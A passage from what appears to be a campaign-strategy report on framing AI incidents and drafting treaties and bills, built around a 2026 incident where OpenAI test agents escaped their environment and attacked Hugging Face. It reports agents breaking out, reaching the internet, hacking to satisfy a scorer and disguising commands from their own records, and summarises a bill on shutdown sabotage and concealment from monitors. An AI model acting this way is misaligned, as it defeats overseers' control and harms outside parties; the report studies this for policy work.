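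Suspicion fell mainly on OpenAI. Holmes, Drew and Efrati wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Hugging Face AI Hack Spooked Employees* that the announcement was easy to read as a boast, and some of Platformer's critics on social media called the whole affair a marketing pitch. But this suspicion can spread to campaigners. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, had already argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that "doomers" added to the hype. After the attack, more than a thousand AI company employees signed a letter asking for tools to slow development, and a rumor spread that OpenAI and Anthropic were behind it and were using safety groups as a front. Alexander, who welcomed the letter, gave the rumor a 30 percent chance of being true. Someone who believes that the people giving warnings say what the companies tell them to will think a correct forecast equally likely whether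 or not those people are reliable, so in the model above, a correct forecast would not increase that person's trust in them.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, worried that many people he knew would look foolish when more evidence came out. They were saying the attack proved that current methods of making AI behave well do not work, but he suspected that OpenAI had never applied those methods to some of the models involved. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, listed five things she had initially got wrong in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), including the number of agents and their motive. She had also not expected the agents to tamper with their own records, but in about 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined, an agent had pretended to run one command while running another. She concluded that the incident was far more severe than she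 had expected, and her list of mistakes makes that conclusion easier to believe.

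## Preparing the explanation of an incident in advance

Cotra and her colleagues spent weeks on the evidence before publishing their account of the July attack. A campaigner who takes a reporter's call on the first day doesn't have that time, and will mostly fall back on an explanation worked out earlier. Communication researchers call such an explanation a frame. The political scientist Robert Entman's widely used definition is that to frame an event is to select some aspects of it to suggest what the problem is, what caused it, who deserves blame and what should be done.

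A group can check a draft statement for a cause, someone responsible and a remedy. *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, a statement by the US consumer group Public Citizen, includes all three. Public Citizen blames the attack at Hugging Face on voluntary self-regulation, and holds both the companies and an inactive Congress responsible. Its remedy is a federal law with mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and regulators who can remove dangerous systems. Very little of this depends on the details of the attack, so the group could have written most of it months earlier, but the statement also explains little about the attack.

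### Episodic and thematic frames

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished episodic frames, which present a single case, from thematic frames, which present the wider conditions behind it. The FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares them to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens. After an AI incident, the episodic account is that one company ran a test badly or built a bad model, while the thematic account is that the usual way of developing AI produces such behavior, so the incident could have happened at another company.

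AI safety groups mostly prefer the thematic account, and some cite Iyengar's experiments as a reason to fight for it. In the 1980s, Iyengar paid adults on Long Island to watch tapes of television news that differed in only one report. In the poverty experiments, some people saw a report on poverty across the country and others saw one about a particular poor person. They then explained in their own words what caused poverty. Iyengar (1990) reported in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* that people who saw the national report tended to blame society, while those who saw the individual case were more likely to blame the poor.

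Iyengar's book *Is Anyone Responsible?* covers further experiments on crime, terrorism, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair. The frames did not always matter, since viewers mostly blamed unemployment on economic conditions whichever kind of report they saw. Later tests by other researchers also had mixed results. Simmons (2019) gave people different accounts of a police shooting, one stressing the officer's record and the other the racial differences between the police and the community. Simmons found inconclusive evidence that the frame changed whom people blamed, but people's race and ideology made a significant difference.

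None of these experiments closely matches an AI incident. An episodic report on poverty led viewers to blame people who had little power to change anything. In an episodic account of an AI incident, the blame falls on a company, which a government can fine or order to stop. Blaming one company may be enough for a group that wants stricter liability, but it is less useful to a pause group, because the company's competitors would carry on.

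### Framing contests after crises

Iyengar's viewers each saw one report, and nobody argued with them. After a real crisis, people hear several competing explanations. *Crisis exploitation*, by Boin, 't Hart and McConnell, examines these framing contests, in which governments and their critics each try to escape blame, gain political support and advance the policies they favor. The paper draws on 15 cases, including Hurricane Katrina, the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the Elbe flood of 2002 and Scandinavian governments' responses to the 2004 tsunami.

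The two sides argue first about how serious the event is, then about who caused it, and then about whether policy has to change. Some leaders gain from a crisis. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, took charge of the flood response and narrowly won re-election weeks later. The Swedish government, however, was still defending its slow reaction to the tsunami long afterwards. The cases suggested that leaders do worse when the cause seems to lie in their own decisions, and better when an expert commission leads the inquiry instead of politicians. Timing and media relations also seemed to matter.

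The researchers presented these as factors for a theory still to be built, which they could not have tested with 15 cases of such different kinds. In a smaller study, Pille and Prins (2018) compared Dutch mayors after riots and found no pattern linking a mayor's framing strategy to political success.

### The claim about the first 72 hours

Some people in AI safety groups claim that leading media largely settle on a dominant frame within 48 to 72 hours of an incident, after which a thematic account may be hard to establish. They attribute this finding to communication research by Entman and Iyengar. But Iyengar measured what individual viewers thought after watching a tape, so his experiments could not show when the media as a whole settle on an explanation.

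Entman provides closer evidence in his comparison of American coverage of two airliner shootdowns, of a Korean plane by the Soviet Union in 1983 and an Iranian plane by the US Navy in 1988. Journalists treated the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical failure. Entman argued that an early interpretation shapes how journalists handle later information. This supports the general idea, but he did not establish a deadline of two or three days.

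The first explanation of an incident can also be discredited within days, as happened after the Madrid bombings. The bombs killed more than 190 people on March 11, 2004, three days before a general election. The government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA the same day. Evidence soon pointed to Islamist militants, and police arrested the first suspects on March 13. The next day, the governing party lost an election it had expected to win.

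For the July 2026 incident, it is unclear when the 72 hours should start. Three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, the public still did not know that OpenAI was responsible. On July 20, Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's use of a Chinese AI model to investigate had drawn more attention than the attack. OpenAI admitted responsibility the next day, and the coverage shifted to "rogue" AI. People kept using that word, but in November they were still arguing about who was to blame.

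Seventy-two hours is therefore a sensible deadline for getting a first explanation to journalists, because that is when they are deciding whom to quote. The deadline isn't a good reason to guess at a cause on the first day, or to give up once it has passed.

### Competing accounts of the July 2026 incident

AI safety researchers were the first to explain the attack as a loss of control, and OpenAI moved towards that explanation. Its July statement called the attack a security incident. By August 26, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) was calling it a "warning shot" and describing dangerous actions "that no human directed". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges the change, explaining that it had at first understood the attack mainly as a security issue.

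The August findings support this account well. Cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and the training then reinforced it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In its reasoning, one agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", but the attack continued.

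There is also evidence that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents violated their developers' intentions. Toner called it an open secret that the best scientists and engineers don't know how to prevent such incidents. But the proposed remedies differed. OpenAI promised better monitoring, more isolated tests and slower progress "when needed", METR wanted companies to log incidents and investigate the worst, and pause groups wanted a halt. If a group said only that the AI had escaped, its audience could still prefer OpenAI's remedy.

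**Corporate negligence.** In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) count 64 days from the first warning signs on May 26 to July 29, when OpenAI found the last copy of the research model still running. In May, staff saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After an alert in June, they decided the test did not need to stop, and in July they restarted tests after agents had taken over an internal system. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues want investigators to start with managers' decisions and hold the company accountable for conventional safety failures. Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute takes the same view.

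OpenAI replies that the leaders who handled the July alert did not understand what another team had seen in May, but this does little to defend its organization. Still, Nguyen and her co-authors go too far when they write that there is no evidence the agents could not be controlled. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access on July 8, the day it lists the affected system as rebuilt. The partial fix therefore failed, though stopping the tests altogether would probably have worked.

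Because METR's investigation left out OpenAI's safeguards, it could add much more to the loss-of-control account than to the negligence account.

**Ordinary security failure.** On this view, OpenAI built a weak test environment and should build a stronger one. One researcher told Scientific American that the company should probably have cut the environment off from the outside world, though he said he didn't know the details of its setup. Another said it seemed poorly isolated and poorly monitored. This account is the most episodic and the most reassuring, because engineers already know how to isolate a computer, but it doesn't explain why the agents tried to get out.

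Some social media users called the attack a marketing pitch, and they were not alone in their suspicion. Within a week, *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) described holes in the company's story and implied that people should wait for independent evidence. An expert quoted by Live Science was more careful, accepting the findings but separating them from the marketing. It is hard to believe that the attack was only a marketing pitch. As Platformer pointed out, OpenAI had failed for days to notice its own models attacking a partner, and law enforcement became involved. The company also delayed training its most advanced models, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity.

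One explanation was that the attack proved open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, protect defenders. Hugging Face, whose business benefits from such models, said that restrictions on a leading American model had prevented its security team from using the model to analyze the attack. The team turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The proposed remedy was to keep open-weight models legal and give defenders wider access to AI, which Nvidia's new alliance also argued for.

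Astral Codex Ten objects that the Chinese model only helped analyze an attack that had already succeeded, and did not identify the culprit. This may be too harsh, since OpenAI itself credited Hugging Face's security team and agents with detecting and stopping the activity. The episode shows that defenders need capable models, but not whether attackers would gain more from them. A company cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, though it can suspend a customer who misuses one it hosts.

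The remedy for language that assigns responsibility to the AI is to name the people who made the decisions. In September the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", and advised them to explain what a system does and who built it. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’* endorsed the warning. Eryk Salvaggio had made a similar case in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. After the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of "secret AI civilizations" inside OpenAI, Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, quoted the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things but objected to the language.

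In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom replied to one such objection and still considered the attack the clearest warning shot so far. Much of this dispute is avoidable, because a company can be responsible for a system it does not fully control. An advocacy group can make both points without the word "rogue" by writing, "OpenAI kept testing agents after they had escaped its restrictions, and they broke into another company."

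### Writing and testing the explanation

For each incident it has chosen to plan for, a group can write a short explanation with blanks for the facts. A pause group's version for an escape might read:

> AI agents that [company] was [testing or using] broke into [victim] on [date]. According to [source], nobody told them to. We do not yet know [open question]. Similar incidents have happened at [companies]. Developers train these systems to complete tasks and cannot reliably keep them within limits. [Company] also chose to [decision], and should answer for it. [Legislature] should [remedy].

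The sentence about similar incidents makes the account thematic, so a list of earlier cases with sources is probably the most useful thing to prepare. Without that list, the claim that the whole industry has the problem is unsupported, and some people will reasonably suspect that only one company has it. For example, Fiora Starlight, a writer quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thinks OpenAI's methods of making models behave well have worked less well than Anthropic's.

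The group should then show the draft to people who don't work on AI and ask them what caused the event, who is responsible and what should happen next. Iyengar used a similar method. A dozen readers are enough to reveal jargon or a missing remedy, but not to measure which of two versions works better. If 30 percent of readers blame the industry after reading one version and 50 percent after reading another, a group would need about 93 readers per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. An online survey can reach that many, though answers given in calm times may not predict reactions during a crisis.

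Some of the readers should argue for rival explanations of the incident. Most of these explanations are partly right, so the best answer often begins by conceding a point. If someone blames the incident on a badly isolated test, the group can agree and then ask why a developer should build systems that attack other companies whenever the isolation fails.

The blanks matter because the facts arrive slowly, as they did in 2026:

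| Blank | July 17 | July 22 | August 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose AI** | Unknown | OpenAI's | OpenAI's, mainly one research model |
| **Number of agents in the attack** | Unknown | Thought to be one or two | About 700 |
| **Purpose** | Unknown | To steal test answers | Mainly to satisfy an automated scorer |
| **Earlier warning signs** | Unknown | None disclosed | Staff saw some in late May |

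*Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that the revised number comes from METR's investigation. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the warning signs. Someone also has to check that the published version has no unfilled blanks, since Greenpeace once sent reporters a press release with one.

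### When the facts do not fit

An explanation written in advance can leave blanks for missing facts and still be wrong as a whole. The Spanish government, which had spent decades fighting ETA, wrongly blamed the group for the 2004 Madrid train bombings before it had evidence of who was responsible. An AI advocacy group could make the same mistake by blaming AI for a blackout, or for a cyberattack like the one on Minnesota's water utilities, before the cause is known.

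A group can reduce this risk by listing, beside each explanation, the findings that would rule it out. If investigators find that a person ordered the attack, the group needs its text on misuse instead of its text on loss of control. If they find that the developer had removed its usual safeguards, the group can still criticize that decision, but it can't cite the incident as proof that those safeguards fail. In the July incident, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attempting dangerous hacking, and it said so in its first statement.

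A group that has published a wrong explanation should correct it openly. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends dated corrections, which record what an organization knew at the time and why it changed its account. OpenAI added such updates to its July statement. A campaign group has more reason than OpenAI to do this, because opponents will keep copies of the original.

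## Drafting treaties, bills and pledges before they are wanted

A prepared explanation of an incident also needs a remedy more specific than "Congress should act." Somebody has to decide which companies a rule covers, how much computing power is too much, and who may inspect a data center. That work takes months, and a policy window may close in weeks, so some groups have drafted bills and treaties in advance or asked politicians to sign pledges that the groups can bring up later.

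### A drug bill, a cyber commission and a climate amendment

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the American drug industry. He was mainly worried about prices. His bill of April 1961 would have required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to license their patents to competitors after three years. In June 1962 other senators' staff met industry lawyers without telling him and removed most of his provisions from the bill.

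On July 15 the *Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused for more than a year to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Kefauver's staff had given the reporter the story. The Senate unanimously passed a strengthened bill in August, and President Kennedy signed the law on October 10, 87 days after the article.

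The requirement to prove that a drug worked had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market under an older safety law. That law, too, had stalled in Congress for years until a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Congress never restored the patent clause, so the scandal helped pass only the parts of Kefauver's bill that looked like a response to a dangerous drug.

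The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018, is a more recent example of drafting ahead. Four of its members were sitting legislators. In March 2020 it made more than 80 recommendations for defending the United States against cyberattacks, and its staff then wrote over 50 legislative proposals that legislators could attach to larger bills. On December 13 the public learned that hackers had broken into government agencies' networks through an update to software from the company SolarWinds. About 25 of the commission's recommendations became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense act.

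Both houses had passed the defense act by December 11, two days before the SolarWinds news broke, so the act was not a response to the attack. President Trump vetoed it for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him. The commission had succeeded mainly by putting its proposals in a bill that Congress passes every year. The SolarWinds attack probably did more to help one of its remaining proposals, a duty to report cyberattacks. Congress left that duty out of the next defense act, even after the Colonial Pipeline attack, and passed it only in March 2022. The agency in charge then missed its October 2025 deadline for the detailed rules.

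The best treaty example is the 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol on hydrofluorocarbons, although no disaster prompted it. These chemicals replaced the ones that the protocol had restricted. They don't harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed an amendment to phase them down, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon proposed another. Supporters kept resubmitting their texts while India, China and the Gulf states resisted. Countries reached agreement in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016. By then Presidents Obama and Xi had agreed to cooperate on the issue, chemical companies were selling substitutes, and negotiators had offered later deadlines to India and several hot countries.

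In each case the text already had a sponsor with a formal role: a subcommittee chairman, four legislators, or a government with the right to propose amendments. The Kigali negotiators also had a parent treaty with its own fund and reporting rules. AI campaigners have drafts, but few such sponsors and no parent treaty.

### The main AI texts

The most detailed treaty draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the California nonprofit where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Aaron Scher and three colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans large training runs and some kinds of AI research but leaves existing AI products in use.

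PauseAI's website outlines a treaty that would create an international agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Training any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 would require the agency's approval, which it would give only if the system's safety could be guaranteed. One test of "more powerful" was whether training took more than 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so this threshold is well below the best models now on sale.

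ControlAI, a campaign group founded in Britain, wants a global prohibition on superintelligence. Its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, proposed to prevent superintelligence for 20 years and to ban, among other things, AI capable of breaking out of its environment. OpenAI's agents did something close to this two years later. ControlAI reports in its *Campaign Statement* for British politicians that it wrote a full draft bill with parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office.

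The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has a Plan A in which governments agree to slow down and check on each other. Plan A is a strategy, so negotiators would still have to write the treaty clauses. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had used the same name in 2025 for a scenario with enough political will for a strong international agreement and perhaps ten years of delay.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington lobbying group, published a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have set up a federal agency to license the most capable systems, track advanced chips and halt dangerous work in an emergency. No member of Congress introduced it. The group ran out of money and closed in 2025, so it could not lobby for the bill when an incident came.

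A much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, did find sponsors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in a headline that the bill "Would Criminalize Today's AI". In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

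| Text | Trigger | Prohibited activity | Enforcement | Verification | Sponsor | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MIRI agreement** | Countries join; no incident needed | Training above 10²⁴ operations; research toward superintelligence | Coalition pressure, then "protective actions" | Chip tracking and inspections | None | Published draft |
| **PauseAI treaty** | Model more powerful than GPT-4 | Training it without a guarantee of safety | International agency | Agency approval; tracking of chip sales | None | Outline |
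| **ControlAI proposals** | No incident needed | Developing superintelligence | National laws, then a global ban | International regime, details open | No government | UK draft bill presented to No. 10 |
| **Plan A** | Governments choose to cooperate | Racing ahead of the agreed pace | Participating governments | Mutual checks | None | Strategy |
| **Center for AI Policy bill** | High capability; separate emergency powers | Building the most capable systems without a license | New federal agency | Chip registration, license reviews | None | Never introduced; group closed |
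| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Building such systems; advanced development during a pause | Federal law and a new department | Federal oversight | Sanders, Casar | Introduced, not passed |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | A "covered incident" | None; companies must be able to shut systems down | Federal orders, fines up to $20 million a day | Audits and inspections after an order | Lieu, Moran | In a House committee |

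The texts that would stop AI development don't need an incident to take effect. Only the AI Kill Switch Act depends on one, and it would let companies continue development.

### How inspectors would check a limit on training

Verification under MIRI's draft would rely on the fact that training a large model takes many specialized chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories.

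1. Each country finds its AI chips and declares every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips.
2. Owners move these clusters into registered facilities that inspectors can monitor.
3. Inspectors also monitor the chip factories, so that new chips go straight to registered facilities.
4. At each facility, inspectors check what the chips are doing. Running an existing model for customers is allowed. Training above 10²² operations needs oversight, and training above 10²⁴ is banned, with a tighter limit on further training of existing models.
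5. To catch banned research, which may need few chips, the coalition interviews researchers and protects whistleblowers.
6. If a country suspects that another is hiding something, it can share its intelligence and ask for an inspection at short notice.

Some arithmetic shows why the limit is 16 chips. In a real training run an H100 might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Reaching the banned level would take

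10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

They would reach the level that requires oversight in 18 days. A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could pass the banned level in 29 days, so inspectors would have to find clusters of that size quickly. That would be hard at first, because nobody has a complete list of chips already sold, and American prosecutors have charged people with smuggling some of them to China.

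The research ban is the weakest part, since a few people with a good idea are much harder to detect than a data center. Scher and his colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but that new training methods could undermine it. They also admit that the political will to adopt it does not exist.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026), three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack (Virtualization & Cloud Review, *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced*). The Virtualization & Cloud Review headline confuses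 drafting the bill with introducing it. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, instead places the representatives' work on the bill shortly after the incident.

The idea went back further, to at least 2024, when California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in a bill that the governor vetoed, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association. A more recent prompt may have been the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, described the order as improvising with a trade law and wrote, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure."

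House lawyers most likely wrote the bill on instructions from the two members' staff. Its file name, LIEU_073, and its layout match those of the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers turn members' ideas into legal text. The footer ends in 13, which is probably the version number. CNBC called Lieu "one of the authors" in a report his office reposted, and no outside group claimed authorship in the statements that accompanied the bill. Groups may have suggested clauses, but there is no public evidence that this was a model bill from an AI safety group.

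**What it covers.** The draft applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The company must offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A "covered incident" is any of four things:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
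- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it escapes control, which includes pursuing a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second requires any harm. Read literally, the third could cover a coding agent that hides one action from a monitor, so a large company might have to file reports constantly.

The bill would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut a system down, and to report a covered incident within 15 days. After such an incident, the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, could order a proportionate response, from suspending accounts to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model and its records for inspectors. It could ask the department to reconsider within 48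 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an order. The department would report each order to Congress, but nonpublic information from companies would be exempt from freedom of information laws.

The draft might not have applied to the July attack. All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026), and the attack began in a test. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a government lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents got out. OpenAI's lawyers could reply that the draft doesn't define "other structured testing". The bill also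 covers systems that companies offer to others, and the main model involved in the attack was unreleased. The department could revise which companies and systems the bill covers, but only Congress could change what counts as an incident.

The other three incidents compared earlier fit no better. The Mythos escape was also a test, and human attackers were behind the Chinese and Mexican hacks. Any group can easily check its own draft against past incidents in this way. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill ten days after the date of the draft and only two days after OpenAI's admission, which left very little time to renegotiate a definition.

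Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026) quotes supporters from the AI Policy Network, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Its list of supporting organizations omits FLI and includes "AI and National Security Lead", apparently the job title of FLI's Hamza Chaudhry, entered by mistake. The announcement also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability.

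ControlAI's US director, Connor Leahy, called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but wanted more done about superintelligence. The bill is a small step for anyone who wants a halt. "We don't slow down how they build their models," Lieu says in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). He also says the bill doesn't cover open-weight models.

Critics doubted the premise. Bill Gates said that AI systems were not yet able to take over computers and resist being shut down, and preferred mandatory monitoring. Lawyers and technologists writing in a University of Florida article (2026) called the bill a policy inspired by science fiction. A shutdown could do damage if hospitals or power companies depended on the system. Under the draft, the department must consider that risk and look at milder measures, such as slowing a system down or switching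 users to an older version.

By late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. A similar Senate bill had already failed. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). One objection is enough to block such a request, and Rand Paul objected (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). The same day, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

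Lieu still hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress begins in January 2027. If it doesn't pass, someone will have to reintroduce it, though its prospects may then be better because Democrats will control both houses and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats. But by December 5 it had been 137 days since OpenAI's admission, 50 more than Kefauver's bill took to become law after the thalidomide story. Having a text ready let Lieu and Moran introduce a bill within two days, but it did not get them a committee vote.

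### What a signature commits anyone to

A pledge is easier to get than a bill and can show which politicians might support legislation. ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in late 2024 and by May 2026 had 125 supporters, less than a tenth of the members of the two houses. It says it has briefed more than 150 parliamentarians, so a large share of those who hear the argument seem willing to sign.

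Politicians may be willing to sign the British statement because it commits them to little. It warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security, and says that the UK can manage the risks by "delivering on its promise" of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. The Labour Party made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour member who signs is mostly agreeing with the party. Signers do not promise to vote for a particular bill. The ControlAI statement for Canada goes further, calling on the country to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. One Canadian MP signed it on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, which makes it hard to compare such lists by counting names.

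In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). When Lord Goldsmith asked what discussions ministers were having about international regulation of superintelligence, the answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described cooperation between testing institutes and did not mention a treaty. Two years of briefings had persuaded dozens of politicians to support a ban in public, which is more than most campaigns have before an incident, but had not changed government policy.

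At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other AI companies pledged to assess their most powerful models for severe risks and to be open about how they did it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the pledge. The letter asked the company to say what it counted as deployment and when it would publish its test results, because the pledge specified neither. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The pledge gave PauseAI grounds for a public complaint but no way to make Google comply.

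PauseAI's French branch, Pause IA, has asked candidates for office to sign pledges. A campaign is a good time to ask because candidates want votes, but they may later find the promise inconvenient. Before the 2010 British election, Liberal Democrat candidates signed a National Union of Students pledge to vote against any increase in tuition fees. The party then entered a coalition government that tripled the maximum fee, and only 21 of its 57 MPs voted against the increase. The party lost 49 seats at the next election, partly for other reasons.

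That pledge was useful to students even though most of the MPs broke it, because it named a vote and anyone could check the result. Parties keep their promises more often than people tend to think. Robert Thomson and colleagues (2017) examined more than 20,000 election pledges in 12 countries and found that parties in government fulfilled a substantial share of them, especially when they governed alone. But those pledges came from party programs, and a party probably feels less bound by a card one of its candidates signed for a small campaign group.

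A group that wants more than a list of sympathizers could ask legislators to sign a specific pledge, such as "If an AI system breaks into an outside organization, I will vote for a law requiring its developer to report the incident within 72 hours." Fewer people would sign it than would sign a general warning, but after an incident the group would know whom to call and what to ask for.

### Rival texts, old numbers and bad laws

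When several groups bring different texts to the same crisis, legislators can say that even the reformers disagree. By mid-September 2026, members of both houses of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). AI safety groups also disagree about which measures to support. ControlAI supports the Kill Switch Act but refuses to back moratoriums on data centers, which it says do not address the risk of extinction.

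Competition between drafts isn't always harmful. Germany's old phase-out law proved useful even though many activists wanted a stronger one. The number of bills was also probably not the main obstacle in Washington. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner as saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." This was eight weeks after OpenAI's admission, so the attack evidently had not been such a moment for Congress. Groups could still agree privately on one clause they would all support. Incident reporting is a good candidate because it appears in the Kill Switch Act and in Public Citizen's demands, and METR has asked companies to log their incidents.

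Drafts also go out of date. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, the limit of 10²⁴ operations that MIRI published in November 2025 would, by July 2028, allow a model as capable as one that needed 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations when the draft came out, which is close to the usual estimate for GPT-4. MIRI's proposal to let an expert body lower the limit solves part of the problem, though governments may be reluctant to hand over that power. Groups should at least revise their numbers every year, and PauseAI's GPT-4 threshold needs revising.

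The most serious objection is that urgency helps bad proposals as much as good ones. Critics usually cite the Patriot Act, but even the 1962 drug law was disputed. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that it had more than halved the number of new drugs without improving their quality, though others blamed much of the decline on different causes. An AI shutdown power could also be abused. A president who disliked a company could look for a minor covered incident and order the company's best model offline, and the company would have to obey while it appealed.

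A crisis can also speed up a law that weakens existing protections. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced around the same time as the Kill Switch Act, would create federal oversight of frontier AI. As introduced, it would also bar states from imposing new audit, risk transparency and incident reporting requirements on developers. On November 19, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a revised version that would keep stronger state laws. A week later, Broadband Breakfast reported that no revised text had been published.

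A group can write down in advance which clauses would make it oppose a bill it otherwise likes, and the amendments that would fix them. It should also reread any bill before asking supporters to call Congress. A call script on 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* says the bill requires tests before AI systems are released, but the July 13 draft contains no such requirement.

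## Becoming a source that journalists call

A group with a good explanation and a draft bill still needs reporters to ask for them. After a technological disaster, reporters usually go first to the government and the company responsible. Critics get less coverage, and local critics may get almost none outside their own town.

### Whom reporters quote after a disaster

The most thorough count comes from coverage of an oil spill off Santa Barbara, California, where a well blew out in January 1969 and coated local beaches with crude oil. In a 1975 paper, translated into Spanish as *Noticias accidentales*, the sociologists Harvey Molotch and Marilyn Lester used the town's newspaper, which had run 860 stories on the spill in two years, as a record of what outside reporters could have reported. They drew a random sample of 195 events from these stories and looked for each one in 19 other newspapers.

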